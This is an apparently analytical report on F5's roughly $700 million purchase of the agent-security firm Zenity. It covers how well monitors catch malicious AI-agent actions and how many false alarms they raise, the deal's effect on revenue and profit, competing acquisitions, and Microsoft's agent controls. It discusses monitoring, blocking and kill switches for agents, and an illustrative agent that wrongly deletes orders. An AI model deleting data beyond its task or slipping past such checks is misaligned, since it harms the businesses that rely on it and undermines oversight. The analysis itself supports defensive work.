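Context about an agent can reduce false alarms by explaining actions that only look suspicious. At the security centre, 49% of the alerts correctly described what had happened, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. For example, an agent's download of 5,000 customer records looks like theft unless someone knows that its job is to make a nightly backup.

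Even if context had removed every one of those alerts without losing a real attack, the share of alerts that were real attacks would only have risen from 0.01% to 0.02%.

The illustrative company could add a second check that is given each agent's task. If it performed as well as Anthropic's second check did on the real actions, it would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about 47 and the 9.9 true ones to about 8.8. About 16% of the alarms would then be real, and one analyst could review them all in a morning, but the company would miss about one more attack a day. The improvement could be smaller, because the remaining false alarms may be the difficult cases that both checks get wrong.

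Context might help more by showing which actions need checking. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a study of defences against impersonation, recommends checking people at high-value moments, such as before a large transfer, because attacks make up a larger share of those moments. Suppose only 20,000 of the company's million daily actions delete data or send it outside, and all 10 malicious actions are among them. If the original detector checked only those 20,000, it would raise 20 false alarms instead of 1,000, and a third of its alarms would be real. Adding the second check would raise that share to about 90%. But the company would miss any attack that used an action it had considered safe.

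### Stopping the wrong actions "without slowing the right ones"

F5's chief executive, Locoh-Donou, said that F5 and Zenity together can "stop the wrong actions without slowing the right ones", Deutscher reports. Whether that is realistic depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If the software automatically blocks any action that raises an alarm, nobody has to review 1,000 false alarms, but the legitimate actions that triggered them fail.

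A typical AgentDyn task takes about seven steps. If the software wrongly blocks 0.1% of steps, it interrupts about 0.7% of such tasks, or one in 140, which an employee may find tolerable. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, it interrupts nearly 3%. *AgentTracer* (2026) tested a check that compares an agent's steps with the user's intent, which wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. The study uses the check to trace attacks afterwards, but if a company used it to block actions, it would interrupt more than a fifth of seven-step tasks.

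F5's promise is most believable for actions that an agent should never take, such as the reporting agent deleting orders. A fixed rule can block these without stopping legitimate work, as long as F5's software can identify which agent is acting.

The promise is much harder to keep for actions that are only sometimes wrong, such as emailing a contract to a client. Even Anthropic's monitor, which could see the user's request and the agent's actions, made too many errors for the promise to hold literally.

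A customer could measure the false-alarm rate by running the joint product in detection-only mode, as Zenity recommends on its website for new rules. At a million actions a day, one day would provide enough harmless actions to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, although staff would have to review the alarms to see which were false. Measuring how many attacks the product misses would take longer, because at 10 attacks a day there are few to count, and missed attacks don't raise an alarm.

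## What will the purchase do to F5's revenue and profit?

F5 expects the purchase to raise its revenue slightly and lower its profit in fiscal 2027, the year ending 30 September 2027. When it announced the deal, it raised its forecast for revenue growth by one percentage point and cut its forecast for adjusted earnings per share by 75 cents. Adjusted earnings per share is profit per share, excluding costs such as stock pay and acquisition charges.

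| | Fiscal 2026, actual | Fiscal 2027, October forecast | Fiscal 2027, December forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 11% | 8–9% | 9–10% |
| Revenue | $3.42 billion | $3.69–3.72 billion | $3.72–3.76 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $17.50 | $18.00–18.30 | $17.25–17.55 |

The fiscal 2026 column adds up four quarters, using F5's results for the first three and FinancialContent's *Why F5 (FFIV) stock is falling today* (2026) for the last. The December growth forecast comes from Deutscher and the earnings range from Faisal. Deutscher also reports that F5 cut the midpoint of its earnings forecast by 4.1%, which matches Faisal's figures.

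F5 would earn $17.40 per share at the midpoint of its new forecast, slightly less than in fiscal 2026, on 9% to 10% more revenue. In October it forecast that earnings per share would rise 3% to 5%. Adjusted earnings per share grew 11% in fiscal 2026 and, according to F5's fiscal 2025 results, 18% the year before.

### Where the 75 cents goes

F5's third-quarter profit implies that it has about 57.5 million shares, so 75 cents a share is about $43 million after tax. At an assumed tax rate of 20%, that is $54 million before tax.

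Some of this is probably the cost of financing the deal. If F5 borrows the full $500 million at 6% a year and spends $200 million of cash that would have earned 4%, the financing will cost $38 million a year, or $19 million to $29 million for the six to nine months of fiscal 2027 in which F5 will own Zenity. The other $25 million to $35 million would be the cost of running Zenity and connecting its product to F5's, minus the extra revenue.

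On these assumptions, the purchase would lower F5's adjusted operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, by about one percentage point. That margin was 35.0% in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Deutscher reports that F5 attributes the lower margin to its planned investment in the integration and expects margins to start growing again in fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028.

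F5 therefore doesn't expect its margin to improve in fiscal 2028 either. It will bear Zenity's costs for that full year, so the deal could reduce profit more than in fiscal 2027 unless Zenity's sales grow quickly.

The adjusted figures also leave out some costs of the purchase. F5's third-quarter earnings were $4.73 a share on the adjusted measure but $3.62 under standard accounting rules, which count stock pay as an expense. The shares F5 will give Zenity's staff to retain them will reduce earnings only under the standard rules. If those shares are worth $150 million, the amount of stock Globes reports, and F5 hands them over in equal parts across four years, they will reduce earnings by about 50 cents a share each year after tax. F5 will probably also have to write off part of the purchase price each year as Zenity's technology ages, and the adjusted figure normally excludes that too.

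### Where the extra revenue comes from

One percentage point of F5's fiscal 2026 revenue is about $34 million. Zenity's $20 million accounts for a little under 60% of that. Deutscher reports that F5 credits the rest, about $14 million, to "increased visibility" into fiscal 2027. Companies usually use that phrase when they have already signed more of the year's sales or can predict them better.

Without Zenity, F5's new forecast implies growth of 8.4% to 9.4%, compared with the 8% to 9% it forecast in October. That would be mildly good news about F5's existing business. But F5 forecasts growth in whole percentage points, so some of the $14 million could come from rounding.

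The $20 million also depends on when the deal closes. Each month of regulatory delay would cut F5's fiscal 2027 revenue by roughly $2 million to $3 million. Even if everything goes to plan, Zenity will supply only about 0.5% of F5's revenue that year.

### How the price compares with Zenity's revenue

Neither company has published Zenity's annual revenue, but F5's forecast of $20 million allows an estimate. If the deal closes between January and March, the $20 million should cover six to nine months of Zenity's revenue.

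| Closing date | Months in fiscal 2027 | Zenity's revenue at a yearly rate | $700 million as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 9 | $27 million | 26 |
| Mid-February | 7.5 | $32 million | 22 |
| 31 March | 6 | $40 million | 18 |

This assumes that the forecast covers all of Zenity's sales after the closing and that F5 isn't being deliberately cautious. The multiples are also based on revenue that Zenity hasn't earned yet. Its revenue over the past year was presumably lower, so multiples based on that would be even higher.

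F5's market value before the deal, $18.4 billion, was a little over five times its fiscal 2026 revenue, a much lower multiple than it agreed to pay for Zenity. Buyers pay more for companies they expect to grow quickly, so the price makes sense only if Zenity keeps growing much faster than F5.

Zenity says its revenue tripled in each of the past two years, and in August Kliger put it in the tens of millions of dollars. If it was $20 million then, the lowest amount that fits that description, and kept tripling every year, Zenity would bring in about $32 million between mid-February and the end of September 2027. F5 forecasts $20 million for that period, which from the same starting point would mean growth slowing to about 75% a year.

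There are less worrying explanations. F5 has good reason to choose a figure it can beat, since missing its first forecast for Zenity would be embarrassing. Kliger may also have been counting the yearly value of signed contracts, which start-ups often quote and which can exceed recognised revenue. But even if F5's forecast is half of what it privately expects, Zenity's revenue would be $53 million to $80 million a year, and the price would be 9 to 13 times that.

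To earn F5 a pre-tax return of 10% a year on the $700 million price, or $70 million, Zenity would need $200 million of annual revenue, assuming it can eventually run at F5's adjusted margin of about 35%. That is roughly six times the $32 million in the middle row of the table.

| Zenity's yearly growth | Time to grow from $32 million to $200 million |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5.4 years |
| 75% | 3.3 years |
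| 200% (tripling) | 1.7 years |

F5 may reach that point sooner than Zenity could alone, because it already has salespeople who deal with large companies. It could also earn money that this calculation doesn't include, for example if Zenity makes F5's guardrails more useful and customers buy more of them. But the calculation also leaves out Zenity's losses until then and the shares for its staff.

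### Why F5's shares fell in October

F5's shares were down 19.4%, at $364.88, on the afternoon of 28 October, according to FinancialContent. The fall cut F5's market value by about $5 billion, seven times what it has agreed to pay for Zenity.

F5 had just published results that beat analysts' expectations. Revenue for July to September was $917.4 million, up 13.3% on the year before, compared with the $885.3 million analysts expected. Adjusted earnings were $4.42 a share, compared with an expected $4.26. The earnings forecast for fiscal 2027, $18.00 to $18.30 a share, was in line with analysts' estimates.

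FinancialContent attributes the fall mainly to F5's earnings forecast for the next quarter. But that forecast only "slightly missed" expectations, which seems too small a miss to explain why the company lost a fifth of its value. Bishop instead emphasizes AI spending, including the planned expansion of F5's AI security sales team. The two explanations are compatible, because spending on salespeople reduces profit before it brings in revenue.

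Other figures may have added to investors' concern. F5's operating margin under standard accounting rules fell to 23.1%, from 25.4% a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to about $91 million, or 9.9% of revenue, from about $280 million, or 32.4%, in the previous quarter. The drop in margin is the more useful warning sign, because one weak quarter of cash flow can simply reflect when customers pay.

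The shares had also become expensive. On 12 October they reached $484.49 after Royal Bank of Canada raised its target price from $508 to $525 (Byerly, 2026, *F5 (NASDAQ:FFIV) Hits New 12-Month High Following Analyst Upgrade*). A target price is what an analyst expects a share to be worth, usually in a year's time. The average target was $416.62 (Griffin, 2026, *F5, Inc. (NASDAQ:FFIV) Stock Has Consensus Target Price of $416.62*). The shares were therefore trading 16% above the average target, so investors could easily be disappointed. Even after the fall, the shares were 42% higher than at the start of the year.

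F5's shares seem to have fallen further in November. News1's figure of $18.4 billion implies a price of about $320 a share just before the deal, 12% below the price on the afternoon of 28 October.

### Investors and the Zenity deal

F5 presented the purchase to investors in a webcast on the evening of 3 December, so the first trading day after it was Friday 4 December. Neither Deutscher nor Faisal reports how the shares moved or quotes a stock analyst on the deal. Faisal expects the market to judge the deal "in the quarters ahead", as F5 either wins customers' spending on agent security or loses it to rivals.

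Byerly and Griffin report analysts' opinions from before both the October fall and the deal. Of the eleven firms Griffin counted, five recommended buying F5's shares, five recommended holding them and one recommended selling. FinancialContent reports that Piper Sandler "downgraded" the shares from Underweight to Neutral after the October results. That would be an upgrade, so either the word or the earlier rating must be wrong.

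Investors who objected to the lower fiscal 2027 margins in F5's October forecast have reason to dislike the December one too. F5 has now cut its profit forecast for that year and doesn't expect margins to grow again until fiscal 2029. Buying Zenity also makes F5's results depend more on AI security, the area where the extra spending had worried those investors.

F5 could have spent the money on its own shares instead. It expanded its share repurchase programme when it published its annual results, according to a headline on InsiderPost. At about $320 a share, $700 million would buy nearly 4% of the company. With the same financing costs as above, that would raise adjusted earnings per share by about 1% in a full year, whereas the new forecast is 4.1% lower than the old one.

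But a buyback wouldn't give F5 anything new to sell. F5 already forecasts slower growth in fiscal 2027 than the 11% it achieved in fiscal 2026, and much of its recent growth came from hardware, which companies replace only every few years. Faisal describes the purchase as a bet that agent security will become a standard item in companies' budgets. If it does, an early position will be well worth a 4% cut to one year's earnings. If companies instead treat agent security as a free feature of the platforms where they build their agents, Zenity is unlikely to reach $200 million in revenue, however well F5 integrates it.

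## Why are security companies buying agent-security start-ups, and who else could do the job?

Security companies buy agent-security start-ups mainly because building the same products would take too long. The companies that make agent platforms could do much of the security work themselves, and Microsoft already sells controls that overlap with Zenity's. F5 is betting that customers will want one security supplier for agents from several makers.

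### Other purchases of 2025 and 2026

| Date | Buyer | Target | Reported price | What the target's product does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Tests AI models and applies guardrails |
| Early 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | About $400 million | Monitors agents, plug-ins and scripts on staff computers |
| 2026 | Cyera | Oasis | $1 billion | Controls the identities and access of agents and other software |
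| September 2026 | Kiteworks | Bonfy.AI | Tens of millions | Controls sensitive data, including data that agents handle |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler | $400 million | Traces agents' decisions and filters harmful prompts and output |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million | Attacks models and agents to find weaknesses before launch |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | Finds agents, checks their permissions and blocks actions |

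Most of these prices come from the press. CrowdStrike hasn't disclosed what it is paying, and *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for both figures. The price of Koi comes from JNS's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Israeli startup Koi in $400 million deal*, and the price of Oasis comes from CTech's *Israel’s cyber industry bets identity will become the next AI security battleground*. The figure for Bonfy.AI is an estimate that CTech reported.

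Koi overlaps with the part of Zenity's product that covers employees' computers. CrowdStrike's two targets, Dreadnode and Fiddler, do different jobs. Dreadnode could test the retailer's reporting agent with more than 100 known attack methods before the sales manager launched it, and rank the weaknesses by severity. Fiddler could then record the agent's reasoning as it worked, so that an investigator could find the step that led it to delete the orders.

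Fiddler also filters prompts and responses, which it says adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request, according to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. Copilot Studio gives an outside supplier one second to answer, so a check that fast could easily finish before an agent acts, though it could still make many mistakes.

CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian product already maps a company's agents. CrowdStrike is adding a "kill switch" that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting. With the two start-ups, CrowdStrike will have much of what F5 is getting with Zenity, for about $200 million less, not counting what it spent developing Falcon Guardian.

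F5 is also taking a bigger risk for its size, since it is paying nearly 4% of its market value for Zenity. Palo Alto Networks paid about 0.3% of its market value for Koi, based on the $132 billion it was worth in December 2025, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus* (2025).

Some much larger deals are only partly about agents. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler, which secures employees' connections to the internet and to company applications. Deutscher also mentions Palo Alto Networks' $4.5 billion purchase of the AI company Applied Compute. When Palo Alto Networks agreed in 2025 to buy CyberArk for $25 billion, its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said the deal would let the company "plant the flag in the future market of agentic AI", CTech reported. But CyberArk was already a large business that protected the accounts of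 employees and administrators, so its price is a poor guide to what an agent-security start-up is worth.

### About 40 competitors

In October 2026, Arora counted 40 companies trying to secure AI agents, at least 20 of them Israeli. The start-ups with Israeli founders had raised roughly $900 million in total, according to CTech.

A few companies raised much of that money. Zenity has raised $185 million. Noma Security raised $100 million in July 2025, CTech reported, and Neo Security raised the same amount a year later, according to Globes' *Neo Security raises $100m to secure AI agents* (2026). If the $900 million includes all three, the other Israeli companies have raised at most about $30 million each on average.

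New competitors can raise money easily. Investors put $5.26 billion into cybersecurity companies worldwide between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter in four years. Israeli start-ups received at least $2.4 billion of it, largely because investors wanted companies that secure AI agents and infrastructure.

They can also find customers quickly. Pluto Security, founded in 2025, says it has more than 40 enterprise customers, while Zenity has a little over 50 after five years. Pluto protects AI tools that employees build for themselves, which is close to Zenity's original business. Pluto has only millions of dollars in recurring revenue and Zenity has tens of millions, so Zenity's customers probably pay much more each. Even so, Zenity's head start in signing up large companies may not be much of an advantage.

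Another newcomer, Rig Security, is working on how to tell an agent from the person whose account it uses. F5 will face the same problem when it connects its products to Zenity's. Rig raised $12 million in September.

### The case for buying now

Zenity has worked on AI assistants and agents since 2023. It connects to products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon, which all work differently and keep changing. F5 would need years to build the same connections, and customers are deploying agents now. In July, F5's chief executive, Locoh-Donou, told Alspach that companies were deploying vulnerable AI models at scale because they "cannot wait" for productivity gains. F5 sells protection, so he may be exaggerating the danger, but the timing matters either way because a bank that signs a three-year contract with CrowdStrike in 2027 probably won't consider F5 again until 2030.

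CrowdStrike expects the products based on Fiddler and Dreadnode to be on general sale by the end of January 2027, less than three months after it announced the deals.

F5 is also buying a team. Zenity Labs has more than 30 threat researchers, according to Otto, and F5 would struggle to hire that many one at a time while 40 other companies want the same people. F5 is adding retention equity because the researchers could still leave after the acquisition. CrowdStrike will likewise pay part of the price of Fiddler and Dreadnode in shares handed over in stages.

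Many customers want fewer suppliers. Citi's *The Wiz effect* describes security chiefs who manage dozens of disconnected tools and want to see everything in one place. Palo Alto Networks has spent years buying companies to meet that demand. A bank that already uses F5's firewall might rather add Zenity to its existing contract than vet a start-up that could close or be sold. But adding Zenity reduces the bank's workload only if F5 combines the products.

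A buyer that waits may also lose its preferred target. In the summer of 2025, the founder of a start-up said that F5 and Zscaler had both approached the company, according to Ynetnews' *Hot AI summer*. The founder wasn't selling but expected competitors to sell soon. F5 announced its purchase of CalypsoAI that September.

### The case for waiting

Palo Alto Networks is both buying and waiting. It bought Koi, but CTech reports that it is deliberately watching the market before deciding which other companies to back or buy. By waiting, it can see which start-ups win customers and which controls the platform makers include for free, though the successful start-ups may become more expensive. Palo Alto Networks was worth more than $330 billion in October 2026, so it can afford a higher price much more easily than F5 can.

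Prices for security start-ups are already high. In September, Palo Alto Networks bought a start-up called Console for a reported $500 million, more than three times its last valuation of $157 million. That deal is weak evidence of what the market will pay, because Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, was an early investor in Console. In October, CrowdStrike was in advanced talks to pay $500 million for Orion, a data security start-up that had raised $38 million. That price would be 13 times the money raised, compared with about four times for Zenity.

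By that crude measure Zenity looks cheap, but F5 is paying roughly 20 times Zenity's expected yearly revenue. KBY Technologies reports that F5 expects Zenity to add at least one percentage point to F5's revenue growth in both fiscal 2028 and 2029. If Zenity adds only one point each year, it will bring in about $100 million in revenue in fiscal 2029, half of what F5 needs for a 10% return on the price.

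Acquired technology can also lose its value quickly. Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, changed its strategy and wrote off the technology it had acquired with two Israeli start-ups, Helios and Enso. Neither was an agent-security company, but F5 faces a similar risk if the makers of agent platforms replace the connections that Zenity relies on.

F5 will own overlapping products too. Zenity and SurePath AI both look for AI tools employees use, and Zenity and CalypsoAI both check prompts. A company that had waited might have bought one product that did all of this.

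### What Microsoft can do without Zenity

Microsoft runs Copilot Studio, so it doesn't need another company's permission to see or stop an agent there. It has been adding controls that do some of Zenity's work.

Microsoft now gives every new Copilot Studio agent an identity called an Entra Agent ID, according to KBY Technologies. Entra is the Microsoft directory where companies keep employees' accounts, so each agent gets its own entry, as a new employee would. If the retailer's reporting agent used this identity to open the orders database, the retailer could give it read-only access, and the database's log would name the agent instead of the sales manager. The new identity would make little difference if the agent kept using the manager's account.

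In October 2026, Microsoft announced further controls based on the idea that companies should treat agents as insiders, like employees who could misuse their access. According to *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026), the controls grant an agent access for one task at a time, score its risk continuously and tighten its access as the score rises. The retailer's agent might get access to the November orders only while it counts the coats. If it began reading customers' home addresses, its score could rise and Microsoft's software could restrict it further.

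*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents the controls as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a premium subscription, and a security system called Project Perception. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), some of the controls require the E7 licence, so companies on cheaper plans won't get them all.

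Microsoft's security product, Defender, also offers an inventory of Copilot Studio agents, a log of what they do and real-time protection. An unofficial guide, *Runtime Protection and External Threat Detection*, warned in May 2026 that these features might still be previews and told companies to check before relying on them.

Finding agents, recording what they do and blocking harmful actions are also central to Zenity's product. A customer that already pays Microsoft for all three may not want to pay F5 for them again. But a customer that uses only Microsoft's tools relies on Microsoft to judge the safety of Microsoft's own agents. An outside supplier has more reason to look for flaws in those agents and publish what it finds, as Zenity did with AgentFlayer.

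### Gartner's praise for Zenity and Microsoft

Gartner called Zenity the "Company to Beat" in April 2026, writing that its design, its "intent-aware detection" and continued interest from users put it "at the forefront" of the field. Zenity chose which passages of Gartner's opinion to quote in its August funding announcement. In a notice at the end of the announcement, Gartner says it doesn't endorse the companies it covers and that readers shouldn't treat its opinions as statements of fact.

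In November, Gartner named Microsoft a Leader in AI agent management platforms for its product Agent 365, according to *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Abdo and Smith, 2026). This doesn't contradict what Gartner wrote about Zenity, because Gartner was judging a different category. But Gartner's April opinion is out of date, because Microsoft has since announced its October controls and Zenity will soon no longer be independent.

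### Will Microsoft keep working with Zenity?

The analyst firm Futurum has asked what will happen to Zenity's links with Microsoft once Zenity belongs to F5, which competes with Microsoft in security. According to KBY Technologies, Futurum says Zenity has ties to Copilot Studio and supplies information for Microsoft's agent risk scoring. If so, a warning from Zenity could raise an agent's risk score and lead Microsoft's software to cut the agent's access.

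Microsoft doesn't appear to have responded in public. KBY Technologies had seen no comment from it, and neither Otto nor Deutscher quotes one.

Zenity depends on Microsoft's cooperation, because Microsoft could remove the setting that connects Zenity to Copilot Studio. According to Zenity's manual, an administrator makes the connection by opening Microsoft's settings, ticking a box that lets Copilot Studio share data with a "threat detection partner" and entering Zenity's address.

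Microsoft would have little reason to remove the connection just to hurt F5. Palo Alto Networks, a much bigger security rival to Microsoft than F5 is, uses the same kind of connection. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm of independent analysts, says any partner can use it, and Microsoft also invites customers to connect tools they have built. Blocking only Zenity would look arbitrary, and blocking everyone would anger customers who want an outside check on their agents.

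Microsoft has been friendly to Zenity so far. In a Zenity announcement about the Copilot Studio link, Microsoft vice president Shay Gurman said the link would make it easier for companies to expand their use of agents with confidence. But Microsoft's venture arm was an investor in Zenity at the time. It will have to sell its shares to F5 when the deal closes, so Microsoft will have one less reason to help Zenity.

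The risk-scoring link may be less likely to last, because nothing suggests that it is open to every supplier. If Microsoft stopped using Zenity's warnings, Zenity could still block tool calls in Copilot Studio, but its findings would no longer affect how much access Microsoft's software gives an agent.

Microsoft could do more damage by including good enough controls in subscriptions that customers already have, even if it left both links in place. KBY Technologies observes that independent suppliers tend to lose ground when a platform's owner builds in the same feature.

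### One supplier for several platforms

Many companies will use agents from more than one maker. The retailer might use Copilot Studio for its sales agent, Claude for its programmers and Amazon's cloud for agents it builds itself. If it relied on each maker's controls, an administrator would have to write the ban on deleting orders three times and update every copy whenever the database changed. An investigator following a request from one agent to another would have to combine three logs. F5's Anand argues that attackers operate in "the seams" between components, according to Otto.

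Microsoft could extend its controls to agents made by other companies. But for full control, it would need much the same access that Zenity needs, and would have to get it from direct competitors such as Google and Amazon. Those companies may be more willing to work with a supplier that doesn't sell a rival agent platform.

A company that runs nearly all its agents in Microsoft's services has much less use for such a supplier. It might do better to start with Microsoft's identities and permissions, and pay for an outside product only if it wants a second opinion or finds a gap.

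Companies that want a cross-platform supplier can also choose one of F5's competitors. According to Otto, Fiddler works with Amazon's Bedrock and Google's kit for building agents, among others. F5's main advantage is that it can block requests in network traffic. Zscaler also inspects traffic, though mostly as it leaves employees' computers rather than as it reaches an application. If CrowdStrike completes its purchases of Zscaler and Fiddler, it could combine knowledge of agents with control over their traffic, as F5 hopes to do with Zenity.
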